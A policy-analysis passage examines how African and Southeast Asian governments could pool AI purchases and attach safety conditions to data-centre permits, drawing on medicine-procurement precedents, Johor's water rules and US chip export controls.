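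Monthly deliveries began in August 2021. The trust expected nearly 50 million doses by the end of December, less than a quarter of its firm order. Richer countries had ordered earlier and been vaccinating people since December 2020. Aspen's factory in South Africa was filling vials with the same vaccine, but that summer Johnson & Johnson shipped millions of doses from the factory to Europe. The company and the EU changed the arrangement only after protests. By 2022 vaccine was plentiful and demand had collapsed. Aspen got a licence to sell the vaccine under its own brand but then received no orders.

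African governments can evidently agree on a joint order within months when a bank backs them, but the order did not give them priority for delivery. A developer short of compute could likewise honour the price agreed with a bloc but serve larger customers first. A joint AI contract should therefore specify a level of service and the refund due if the developer fails to provide it.

### Offers and orders in the African Pooled Procurement Mechanism

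African Union leaders agreed in February 2024 to create a permanent system for buying medicines together, the African Pooled Procurement Mechanism. Africa CDC, the Union's public health agency, runs it. Devex's *The AU plans to pool resources to unify 50B pharma market* describes it as an expansion of the Africa Medical Supplies Platform, which connected governments with suppliers during the pandemic. Africans spend about $50 billion a year on medicines and vaccines, according to allAfrica, so even a modest discount would save a lot. Governments also expect less help from abroad. Under the strategy described in KFF's *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* (2026), the United States will reduce its funding for health supplies after the 2026 fiscal year and expects recipient countries to pay a growing share.

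In May 2026 Africa CDC announced the results of its first tender, which covered ten medicines for reproductive, maternal and newborn health in ten member states. It reported prices 30–90% below the members' benchmarks.

Health Policy Watch's *What Turns Africa’s Pooled Procurement Pledges Into Paid Orders?* (2026) makes clear that these were offers. The tender led to framework agreements with several suppliers, which set the terms for later purchases. A government that wants the medicine must still place its own order, accept a cost estimate and provide a deposit or guarantee. Africa CDC's announcement gave no prices for individual products and no delivery costs. If a ministry used to pay $1.00 for a delivered ampoule and the tender price is 60 cents, it appears to save 40%, but 25 cents in delivery and fees would reduce the saving to 15%.

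The deposit itself could be an obstacle, because a ministry that receives its budget quarterly may have to wait for the next payment before it can order. If ten ministries order on different dates, the supplier gets a series of small orders instead of the large one it bid for. Africa CDC has proposed a capital fund to cover the gap, which would bring the mechanism closer to PAHO's. In November 2026 Afreximbank offered trade finance and payment guarantees on condition that governments commit to buying for several years.

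By mid-October eight states had signed up to the mechanism, 15 more had said they intended to join and 89 manufacturers had registered, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Pooled Procurement Mechanism Seeks to Lower Medical Product Costs* (2026). This Africa CDC statement describes framework agreements as "the next step", which seems to conflict with the agreements announced in May. The phrase may refer to new agreements with African manufacturers, the statement's main subject. Sudan, South Sudan and Botswana signed in November, according to allAfrica's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026), apparently bringing the total to 11 of 55 states.

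Ghana joined the African pooled procurement scheme on August 21, largely to give its manufacturers a larger market. Officials quoted in *Ghana joins African pooled procurement to unlock vaccine market access* (Dankwah, 2026) expect that market to grow from about 33 million people to more than 1.4 billion. Ghana's regulator will still decide which products may enter the country.

Supporting local manufacturers can conflict with saving money. The African Union wants the continent to make 60% of its health products by 2040, and allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches Pooled Procurement to Bolster Local Pharmaceutical Industry* describes the mechanism as giving priority to African manufacturers. A new factory in Accra may well charge more than an established one in India. An AI pool would face a further problem if its members insisted on buying from local firms that adapt foreign models. A safety clause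 would then bind the local firm, which has no control over what the foreign developer does.

The mechanism also has to share its members' orders with regional pools. Health ministers from the Southern African Development Community signed a charter for their own purchasing service on November 12, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *SADC ministers sign pooled-procurement charter for medicines; Tanzania first to sign* (2026). Five countries have joined a southern African pool, with projected savings of $200 million. Africa CDC presents the continental and regional schemes as complementary, but an order placed through one does not add to the other's volume.

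### Pooling inside a country

The savings a pool reports are weak evidence, because the pool chooses which old prices to compare with. Economists have tried to make fairer comparisons.

Dubois and colleagues examined 40 medicines in the Philippines, Senegal, Serbia, Tunisia, Zambia, the Indian state of Kerala and three South African provinces, mostly between 2015 and 2017. They compared the prices paid by central public agencies, public bodies buying separately and private buyers. For nine common medicines in the Philippines, the average price per dose was $0.11 for the central agency, $0.46 for public bodies buying separately and $0.77 for private buyers. But the central agency bought only some of the nine, so these averages cover different sets of medicines.

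The price gap shrinks with better comparisons. Dubois and colleagues found that central agencies paid about 41% less than private buyers for the same medicine in the same country and year, and 33% less for the same brand. Governments may also choose to centralise the medicines that are easiest to get cheaply, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 15%.

The discount from central buying also shrank as sellers became fewer. Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares, which is 100% for a monopoly and 50% for two equal companies. In the estimate that corrects for governments' choices, the discount disappeared once the index reached 46%, slightly below the level for two equal companies. Without the correction, it disappeared at 87%, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

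### Pooling across countries

Wang and Zahur (2024), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied purchases of antibiotics and of medicines for HIV, malaria and tuberculosis in 106 countries from 2007 to 2017. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against those three diseases, paid for all the purchases. Countries could buy through the Global Fund's international pool, United Nations agencies, a national medical store or other bodies such as charities, or directly from the manufacturer. Many switched channels over the years, so Wang and Zahur could compare what the same country paid for the same medicine through different channels.

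The table shows their estimates of how much cheaper each channel was than buying directly.

| Purchases | Global Fund pool | UN agencies | National medical store |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 23% | No clear difference |
| By countries buying small amounts | 43% | 32% | No clear difference |
| By countries buying large amounts | 22% | 17% | 23% |
| With few sellers | 37% | 29% | No clear difference |
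| With many sellers | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Of medicines approved before 1990 | 36% | 29% | No clear difference |
| Of medicines approved in 1997 or later | 15% | 13% | No clear difference |

Both studies report percentages taken directly from a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates the larger ones, so a reported 43% is really about 35%. Wang and Zahur also adjusted for the possibility that countries switched channels for reasons related to price, and found overall discounts of 21% for the Global Fund pool and 16% for UN agencies.

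Individual orders through the Global Fund pool were only slightly larger than direct ones, so bulk discounts on single orders explain little of the gain. It came mainly from negotiating many countries' orders together. Pooling also cut the share of late deliveries by 26 percentage points. But countries had to order much earlier, and the average time from order to delivery rose by 105 days, or about 80%.

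### Which case frontier AI resembles

Dubois and colleagues found that pooling helps least when there are few sellers, whereas Wang and Zahur found that international pooling helps most in that case. The results are consistent because Dubois and colleagues studied pooling within countries, and Wang and Zahur also found that national medical stores got discounts only where there were many sellers. A company with little competition can withstand losing one health ministry as a customer much more easily than losing the Global Fund pool, which 68 of the 106 countries used at least once.

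As in the international case, frontier AI has few sellers and many small buyers, but the African Union matters far less to AI developers as a customer than the Global Fund does to makers of HIV medicines. On the earlier estimates, the whole continent supplies at most 1.5% of Anthropic's revenue and perhaps only 0.4%, and governments account for just part of that. A pool of African ministries would therefore bargain from the same position as a national medical store, or a worse one, despite being international.

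Frontier models are also very new products, and international pools got their smallest discounts on the newest medicines. Slow purchasing would be another handicap. A 105-day delay matters little for a medicine approved in 1985, but AI developers often release a new model in that time. A joint contract should therefore cover whatever models the developer currently sells instead of naming one.

Market concentration depends on what a government wants to buy. Suppose five developers had 35%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the market for office assistants. The HHI would be 26.5%, which is low enough, according to Dubois and colleagues' figures, for even a national pool to expect a discount. Open-weight models are the closest thing in AI to generic medicines, because several companies may host the same one. The strongest cybersecurity models may have only one or two sellers.

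### What governments have bought so far

The United States already pools AI purchases within its government. In August 2025 its central purchasing agency, the General Services Administration, announced that federal agencies could get ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, and Google charged 47 cents per agency. These prices resemble a free trial more than a volume discount, and the companies presumably hoped that civil servants would get used to their products.

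Buyers with more ordinary budgets have also secured good prices. California State University paid roughly $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for about half a million students and staff, or less than $2 per person per month.

Changing a developer's rules has proved harder. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In February 2026 it demanded that the company drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department moved to exclude it from defence work as a "supply chain risk". The department wanted fewer restrictions, whereas a safety-minded bloc would want more, but the case still shows that a developer may give up a large government contract to keep its own rules.

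Most agreements elsewhere involve a single country. Britain signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and in February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic covering health, education and other public services.

GÉANT, a European association of national research networks, offers a closer model for a joint contract. It has run joint tenders for cloud services for universities and research institutes in about 40 countries. It negotiates the framework once, and each institution then places its own orders. The services include the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell access to frontier models. An African or ASEAN body could use the same structure and add safety terms to the framework.

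### Safety terms for a joint contract

- **Test results.** The developer would hand over its safety evaluations before it moved government users to a new model. If the bloc wanted results in Hausa or Javanese, the contract would say who runs those tests and who pays.
- **Incident notice.** The developer would report serious incidents to a named regional team within 72 hours, including incidents during tests of unreleased models. The contract can define an incident directly, so nobody has to wait for 15 ratifications.
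- **Version freezes.** The developer would keep a tested version available for an agreed period. Developers already sell dated versions of their models, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public one. The freeze should apply to the model and leave the developer free to update the filters around it, or it would block urgent security fixes. A White House memorandum of April 2025 tells US agencies to seek a related protection, notice before a supplier adds new AI features.
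- **Audit rights.** The bloc's auditors could examine records of how the developer handled members' data and read an independent report on its security. Few developers would let them wander through its test environments, and a small customer probably shouldn't spend its bargaining power on asking.
- **Continuity of service.** The developer would give notice before it suspended an account, help users export their data and refund unused payments. No contract can stop the US government from ordering a suspension, as it did in June 2026. The bloc would be better protected if it had agreements with several suppliers, including a host of open-weight models.

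A bloc could enforce these terms by withholding payment or ending the contract. It would need an organization to sign and manage the contract, as PAHO does for vaccines. Smart Africa, the alliance behind the Africa AI Council, is one candidate because it has already promoted bulk purchases of internet capacity.

Safety terms compete with discounts because both reduce the developer's profit. Suppose ten governments together want 200,000 licences at $10 a month. The developer would receive $24 million a year, or $12 million in profit if half of its revenue is profit. Providing incident notices would cost it $2 million a year, as in the earlier example. It should agree to provide them if it sees at least a 17% chance that the governments would otherwise buy elsewhere.

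If the governments first negotiate the price down to $6, revenue falls to $14.4 million while costs stay at $12 million, leaving a profit of only $2.4 million. The developer would then accept the incident term only if it thought the chance of losing the contract was at least 83%. Testing in several regional languages would cost $20 million, which exceeds the whole profit at either price, so the governments would have to pay at least $8 million of that cost at the higher price and $17.6 million at the lower one.

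A contract at $1 per agency gives the buyer even less to threaten with, unless the developer expects to charge much more later. African governments that mostly want cheap access may be happy with such an offer. If they also want safety terms, they should ask for them before the discount.

### The models that developers ration

Money helps least in getting access to the models most useful for defending computer systems, because developers choose who can use them. Anthropic released the first Mythos model in April 2026 to about 50 organisations, led by large American technology companies, and in June extended access to about 150 more in over 15 countries. OpenAI also reserves its most capable cybersecurity tools for users it has vetted. Even the EU waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model.

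These developers are choosing customers partly by the importance of the systems they protect and their ability to keep the model secure. An African power company cannot meet those criteria by offering a higher price. The count of 15 countries does not show whether any African or ASEAN cybersecurity team applied. The Congolese ministry's successful request to Anthropic was for the general availability of Claude, which is much easier to grant.

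A bloc could instead share the cost of qualifying. One regional team would build a secure facility, have its staff vetted and use the model to examine software that many members rely on, such as mobile payment systems. Members would receive a list of weaknesses to fix without ever handling the model themselves. ASEAN's regional computer emergency response team, which opened a centre in Singapore in 2024, could host this work.

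Under that arrangement, the host would accumulate details of unrepaired weaknesses in its neighbours' systems, which some neighbours might not want another country to hold. Members could limit the risk by submitting only commercial or open-source software that they all use and by keeping military and intelligence systems out.

### Whether a buyer can change how a product is made

A sceptic could accept everything above and still argue that medicine pools are a weak precedent for AI safety. Oxytocin is a standard product, and pooled purchasing only lowers its price. A bloc concerned about frontier models wants the developer to work differently, for example by securing its test environments or training a model to refuse more requests. Buyers can also test oxytocin in a laboratory, but they cannot easily check whether a developer has kept a promise about its internal security.

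This is a strong objection, but medicine pools do more than bargain over price. PAHO's fund supplies vaccines that the World Health Organization has prequalified, a process that can include inspecting the factory. To sell through the fund, a manufacturer therefore has to meet standards for production as well as for the finished vaccine. But the purchasing officers did not have to write those standards or check compliance alone. AI has no equivalent of prequalification, and a contract that only demanded a "safe" model would leave both sides arguing about what they had agreed.

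Large buyers have occasionally got manufacturers to change a product. From 1996 UNICEF, which buys vaccines for much of the developing world, required makers of oral polio vaccine to put on each vial a label that changes colour with exposure to heat, so that a nurse can see when to throw the vial away. UNICEF could insist on this because it bought a large share of the world's supply and the label was cheap. African governments don't have a large share of the AI market, which is a reason for them to choose changes that are equally cheap and easy to check.

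Think Global Health's *Multilane Procurement Amid the America First Health Agenda* argues that standard specifications and simpler regulatory procedures may do more for competition and reliable supply than pooling alone, without forcing everyone to buy through one central body. Similarly, ten governments could use the same safety clauses in separate contracts with an AI developer. They would give up some of the bargaining power they would have if they bought together, but the developer could meet the requirements of all ten contracts with one reporting system, and no government would have to send money to a common fund.

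A bloc could adapt Gavi's offer for an Ebola vaccine to pay for safety work that a developer would not otherwise do. In November 2026 Gavi committed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a vaccine against the Bundibugyo strain if the final trials succeed. A bloc could similarly promise to buy a fixed number of licences from any developer whose model passed published safety tests in Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. The developer would decide how to make its model pass, and the bloc would pay nothing if it failed. Both sides would have to trust the organisation running the tests, and the order would have to be large enough to justify the developer's work.

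## Setting conditions on data centres hosted in the region

Some countries have more to offer AI developers as hosts than as customers. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the country's yearly economic output. A government in this position could let companies build only if they accept safety conditions.

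### What a developer needs from a site

A data centre's first requirement is electricity. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip first sold in 2022, draws about 14 megawatts (MW) day and night, including cooling. The site also needs water or another way to remove heat, land near a substation, and fibre-optic cables. The company must be able to import its chips and will want some assurance that officials will honour the permits they issue.

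A training site runs thousands of chips as a single machine for weeks or months. The chips have to sit close together because they constantly exchange results. The site itself can be almost anywhere with cheap power, because no user is waiting for an answer. A site that serves users can be smaller, but it needs good network connections, and some customers, such as banks, may want it inside their own country. Distance from users matters less than it used to. A request from Lagos takes roughly a tenth of a second to reach Europe and come back, which few people will notice if the model takes twenty seconds to answer.

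Hosting a training site is more valuable for safety than hosting a serving site, because the host could learn about a dangerous model before its release. A serving site usually runs a model that is already on sale. Both kinds of site hold a copy of the model's weights, so a thief could steal them from either.

### What the host still controls after construction

Before construction, the host controls planning permission, the grid connection, the water supply and any tax breaks. But the developer has spent little by then, and a refusal means only the extra cost or delay of using its next-best site. A company that can't build in Indonesia may build in Thailand and still serve its Indonesian customers, whom it would lose if it left the Indonesian market.

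Once a data centre is built, the building and substation cannot be moved, while the government can still raise taxes and power prices, cut the water supply or refuse to renew a licence. However, most of the money goes on equipment that can be moved. At 2025 prices, a 100 MW AI site cost very roughly $5 billion, of which perhaps $3.5 billion went on chips and servers. Moving them abroad may require permission. Malaysia, for example, has controlled exports of high-performance AI chips since July 2025, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains. Rerouting the work is much easier, because a developer with spare capacity elsewhere can send its users' requests to another country within minutes.

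Often the developer doesn't own the data centre it uses. Operators such as Bridge Data Centres build sites and rent them to tenants, so the operator bears the sunk cost but has no say in how the tenant tests its models. A safety condition therefore has to bind the tenant through the lease.

Host countries also sink money into supporting data centres. Malaysia plans to add up to 8 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired power by 2030 to meet data centres' growing needs, according to Fortune (2026). If the data centres left, Malaysia would have power stations without enough customers, and a developer would know this when a minister threatened to evict it. A government should therefore put its safety conditions in the first permit, along with a procedure for updating them.

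### How much of the world's capacity is in Africa and Southeast Asia

Analysts measure data centres by the power their computers can draw, and their totals for Africa differ. ITWeb reports an industry estimate of 360 MW operating, 238 MW under construction and 656 MW planned. In *Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026), an analyst puts the operating total at 500–600 MW.

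*The infrastructure imperative*, from Southeast Asia Infrastructure, projects that the region will have 5.2–6.5 GW of data centre capacity by 2030, about triple the current total. That implies about 2 GW today, which looks low. Malaysia had about 1,025 MW at the end of 2025, according to NewPages' *Malaysia's data center capacity set to double by end-2026* (2026), and Singapore had about 1,400 MW, so these two countries together account for more than 2 GW.

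The world total is the least certain figure. ITWeb's figure of 0.6% for Africa's share implies about 60 GW worldwide, but *Africa’s digital capacity lags as 1.4b people shares 1% compute power* (The Guardian Nigeria, 2026) gives 122 GW.

| Region | Operating capacity | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 360–600 MW | 0.3–1% |
| Southeast Asia | 2,000–3,000 MW | 2–5% |
| World | 60,000–122,000 MW | 100% |

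These totals cover all data centres, including the many that run banking and telephone systems, so they are a poor guide to how many AI chips each region has.

Africa hosts too little data centre capacity to force conditions on a frontier developer. ITWeb reports that even if companies build everything they have announced there, the continent will only keep its present share of global capacity. Knight Frank's *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* (2026) forecasts that the world will add 33 GW in two years, 63% of it in North America. Africa has plenty of undersea cables, but electricity is the main constraint, particularly in South Africa, according to Baker McKenzie's *The megawatt and the token* (2026).

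Southeast Asia is in a better position because it can build quickly while American projects wait for grid connections. It has about half of the data centre capacity under construction in the Asia-Pacific, with 1.0 GW in Malaysia and 859 MW in Thailand, according to W.Media's *APAC data center pipeline reaches 26.5 GW as AI demand drives expansion*.

### What Johor has asked of its data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they strained its land, water and electricity, and the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor gained $35 billion of investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Investors included Amazon, Microsoft, Tencent and Alibaba. Projects now planned or under construction would raise Johor's capacity about eightfold, to 7,000 MW.

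Malaysia's central bank estimates that a 50 MW data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200. At that rate, data centres with a total capacity of 7,000 MW would use as much electricity as 3 million households, well over twice the number in Johor. Protests this year over one data centre complex in Johor were the first of their kind in Malaysia.

Johor began vetting projects more strictly in 2024. Late in 2025 it banned two types of data centre that can need up to 50 million litres of water a day. New projects must also show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects it to be renewable. A state committee checks each application before planning permission. Nineteen data centres asked for a total of 73 million litres of treated water a day and were approved for 21 million, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil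 litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026).

Companies adapted. The Chinese operator ZDATA told Reuters it uses only treated wastewater, and Japan's NTT said it would install a closed cooling system. Investment continued after 2024, which suggests a host with a good site can set demanding conditions without driving companies away. But an analyst at the property firm Savills reported more inquiries about Thailand as Malaysia tightened its scrutiny, a sign that stricter conditions may lead some companies to look elsewhere.

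However, water and power are easier to regulate than AI safety, because the operator controls them, meters can measure them, and residents notice when they run short. None of the reported conditions concerned the models that tenants train or run. Selangor, Malaysia's richest state, has instead used its bargaining power to support local industry, asking for 30% local content in areas such as chip design and cooling systems.

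Safety conditions might also have to involve two levels of government. Johor's committee handles planning and water, while the federal trade ministry deals with chips, and the two don't always coordinate. In October 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained in parliament that projects are sometimes approved without regard to the available water, as Alhadjri (2026) reports in *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*.

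Malaysia's most useful leverage may have been over Chinese developers. They use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train models on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). A company called Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Chinese companies had few other ways to use the best American chips, and the host of a training site is well placed to set conditions on an open-weight model like Alibaba's Qwen before its release. Malaysia does not seem to have asked for any safety measures, and American rules have since made this leverage much harder to use.

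### A Kenyan plan and an Emirati deal

In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. The main project was a data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that would run on geothermal power. The first phase was to have a capacity of 100 MW, and the companies said the site could grow to 1 GW. They hoped to open it within about two years, and it had not opened by the end of 2025.

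Kenya's electricity demand peaks at about 2.4 GW, so the first phase would add 4% to that peak and the full project more than 40%. The package also included training, better internet connections and AI models in Swahili and English. The announcement mentioned no conditions on testing or securing models, which is unsurprising because Microsoft could build in dozens of other places and Kenya had no other comparable offer.

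The UAE has bargained far more successfully. In May 2025 it agreed with the United States on a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate. Chatham House attributes this success to the UAE's capital, energy and geopolitical position, which it traded for a place in the American data centre system and access to advanced models.

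The UAE made substantial concessions in return. G42 had already removed Chinese equipment and sold its Chinese investments, and the government promised to invest in data centres in the United States. When the United States approved a large sale of Nvidia chips to G42 in November 2025, it attached security and reporting requirements. The main security conditions on this site therefore came from the United States, as the supplier of the chips.

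The deal is also poor evidence for bargaining as a bloc, because Saudi Arabia, another member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, negotiated its own chip purchases. Few African countries could copy the UAE, since most lack both its spare electricity and its money to invest abroad.

### Safety conditions a host could attach

*Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* (Sidney, 2026) lists control over infrastructure among the main sources of power over AI companies, along with market access and procurement. It warns that Africa could supply sites and workers without influencing the rules. A host that wanted some influence could attach five conditions to a permit.

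| Condition | What the company would do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Security standard | Vet staff, control entry and encrypt model weights | US terms for chip sales to the UAE |
| Reports of large training runs | Tell the host when a customer plans to exceed a set amount of computing | A US order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Inspection | Admit inspectors and show them usage records | US checks on exported chips |
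| Chip register | List the operator, the location and the number of chips | A Malaysian proposal of November 2026 |
| Emergency shutdown contact | Keep someone on call who can disconnect machines | None publicly known |

No African or ASEAN government seems to have imposed any of these for the sake of AI safety. Malaysia has come closest. On November 12 its trade minister said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The minister also said the government expected applicants to disclose who would run each site, where it would be and how many AI chips it would receive. The government wanted to stop companies from illegally re-exporting American chips, but a safety regulator could use the same disclosures to find out which sites are large enough to train a frontier model.

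A site's electricity use provides a simple check on a chip register, though it can't show what the chips are doing. If an operator declares 2,000 H100s and the site draws 14 MW, the site probably has several thousand more chips or a lot of other equipment.

The host needs usage records for that. The operator can usually count how many chips a customer rents, and for how long, without reading the customer's data. Training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations takes roughly 7 million hours of H100 time. A host could require notice from any customer that expects to use that much for one model. Serving a model to millions of users can take as many chip-hours, so the customer would still have to say what the work was. A customer could avoid the threshold by splitting the work between Johor and Bangkok, unless both governments sent their reports to one regional office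 that added them up.

Inspectors would learn less from walking round the building. They could check the locks, the cameras and the number of chips, but a rack of servers looks much the same whatever model it runs. A small regional team of specialists would probably learn more than eleven national teams that each visited a few sites a year.

An emergency contact at each data centre would cost almost nothing. It could help if an AI agent had broken into a company's servers in Johor, or if criminals were renting chips there. The person on call should be able to isolate one customer's machines and preserve the records, because cutting power to the whole building might also shut down a bank's or hospital's systems. Shutting one site would not stop a model that also ran in Virginia and Ireland, since the developer's software would send users' requests there.

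### The American rules on chips

The United States sets the most effective conditions on foreign data centres because nearly all of their operators want American chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, sets out a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026.

One part applies worldwide. A supplier needs an American licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. This applies even if the customer only uses the chips over the internet. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips to recommend products or posts.

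Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power. About 760 H100s reach it. That many chips would need more than a year to train a model at the EU's threshold, so the rule affects many customers that are far from the frontier. An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the chips over several linked sites.

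Another part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling locations. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a site in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can.

The department also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister responded within two days, saying that data centre operators should comply and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the requirements.

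The rule weakens Southeast Asian hosts because they can no longer easily play Chinese tenants off against American ones. Projects that relied on Chinese demand may also struggle, as The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) warns. A government with half-empty data centres is less likely to impose conditions on the American companies that could fill them.

But the rule also helps with one safety condition, because it requires data centres to investigate their customers' identity and ownership. A host could ask for a copy of those records, which would give it much of what it needs for a register at little extra cost to the company. American officials might welcome this, since it would make smuggling harder.

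Most African countries have more freedom. The rule formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the US government never enforced and which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Egypt is among the countries that still need licences. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa do not need them, although the restriction on serving Chinese customers applies there too.

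### Competition between neighbours

Singapore's pause on new data centres shows how quickly a neighbour can benefit when one host turns projects away. Governments also compete by offering tax holidays and cheap power, and companies could see a safety condition as another reason to build elsewhere.

This fear seems exaggerated for conditions that are cheap to meet. A 100 MW site running at 80% of its capacity uses about 700 million kilowatt-hours a year, so a price difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour is worth $7 million a year. If a reporting duty costs $2 million a year, the figure assumed earlier for incident notices, it costs the company as much as an increase of about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in the price of power.

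Delay is much more expensive. If the site's $3.5 billion of chips and servers stay useful for five years, each month they sit idle wastes about $58 million. Speed is also a large part of Malaysia's appeal. A consultant quoted in Newswav's *Southeast Asia’s data centre boom reshapes regional tech landscape* attributes Malaysia's lead over Indonesia largely to standard permits and predictable supplies of power and water. A host can probably add a register or an emergency contact without losing investors, but it should avoid an inspection that delays the opening by three months.

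A common ASEAN standard would stop members from undercutting one another on safety while leaving them free to compete on tax and power. It could also save companies time if an inspection in one country counted in the others. Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore could start without the rest, since they host most of the region's capacity. The standard would have to stay cheap to comply with, however, because developers can also build in India, the Gulf or North America. Members still hoping for their first large site might resist the standard.

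African governments have an advantage here because the continent has few large AI sites, and so few owners to object to new rules. The World Economic Forum cites a McKinsey estimate that African demand for data centre capacity could grow from about 0.4 GW to between 1.5 and 2.2 GW by 2030. A standard agreed now would apply to most of the sites that meet this demand. If each government waits for its first investor, it will probably accept whatever terms that investor prefers.

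### Minerals

Africa is a much more important supplier of minerals than of data centre sites. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines around 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the ban with quotas that October, and prices rose sharply. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020, which led foreign companies to build smelters there.

Mineral exports give governments little direct influence over AI developers, who buy finished chips. Most Congolese cobalt goes to refineries in China and then into batteries, so an export ban would hurt carmakers long before it hurt OpenAI. Minerals are better suited to bargaining with other governments over investment and trade.

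Leicht recommends that countries occupy bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, but he means advanced manufacturing more than mining. Chatham House gives the example of the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASEAN's nearest equivalent is probably Malaysia's chip packaging and testing industry, which handles roughly an eighth of the world's output. Other countries can do the same work, but they would need years to replace that much capacity.

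### Shared computing centres

A bloc could also build its own computing capacity. The $60 billion fund in the Africa Declaration is the most ambitious such proposal, although it would also pay for other things. At 2025 prices, the whole fund would buy about 1.2 GW of data centres with chips, two to three times what Africa has now. But $60 billion is a target, equal to about 2% of the continent's yearly output, and the declaration did not say how much each government would contribute.

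Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Africa Holds Just 0.6% Global Data Centre Capacity*, reports a forecast that African capacity will reach about 1.2 GW by 2030, under a headline that attributes the growth to a "$60bn AI Drive". The fund may contribute little to that growth, since the operating, unfinished and planned projects in ITWeb's figures add up to almost the same total.

A much smaller centre would be enough for safety work. One with a thousand chips would cost perhaps $50 million, including the building, and could run several of the largest open-weight models at once, so researchers could test them in African languages. Governments might not need to build it themselves. Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria over the following years.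 A bloc could rent some of these as they become available.

One model for sharing a supercomputer is LUMI in Finland, which the EU and a group of countries jointly paid for. Each country receives computing time in proportion to its contribution. Chatham House argues that such sharing works best among states that face a common threat, trust one another and can enforce discipline, and that small groups will find it easier than large groups.

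The American chip rule would also constrain an African centre serving all 55 members, because the arms embargo list includes the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Zimbabwe as well as China. The centre would need a licence to give companies from those countries more computing than the threshold allows. Universities and small firms would rarely use that much, but the centre would still have to track their use.

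### Leicht's plan for an allied frontier model

In a June interview with Reed (2026), Leicht estimated that a group of allied states would need about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier model, and that every six months of delay would add around $100 billion. He has in mind Europe, the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, which would pool money, researchers and their influence over the chip supply chain.

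The attraction of owning a frontier model is independence, since a country cannot otherwise be certain of having one. Leicht argues that other strategies are bets, for example that cheaper models will stay close behind the best ones or that the United States will keep selling access.

Leicht doubts the project will happen. It would have no clear business case, so finance ministries would be borrowing for a gamble. It would need about 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, more than anyone can currently buy. Its engineers would also need American coding agents, at least at first, because these now do much of the work at frontier companies. The US government could block both the chips and the agents, or retaliate through tariffs or military intelligence. Leicht sees little reason for Washington to supply chips for a foreign model as capable as Fable when it had just restricted Fable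 as too dangerous.

The plan is less attainable for the African Union and ASEAN than for the allies. Spending $125 billion a year would take about 0.4% of the allies' combined economic output, but about 3% of ASEAN's and 4% of the African Union's. Three million chips and their cooling would draw around 6 GW, at least ten times Africa's present data centre capacity.

Both blocs could still gain if the allies went ahead, because another supplier would give them a better alternative if talks with American and Chinese companies failed. Johor, where 7 GW of data centre capacity is planned, might even host some of the chips. But a new developer that starts years behind will be under pressure to test less thoroughly, so the partners would have to agree on safety duties before it began trying to catch up.

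Leicht prefers a more modest deal, in which a country hosts data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. The UAE's deal is roughly like this. A Southeast Asian government negotiating such a deal could add a chip register to the contract while the company still needs a permit from the government.

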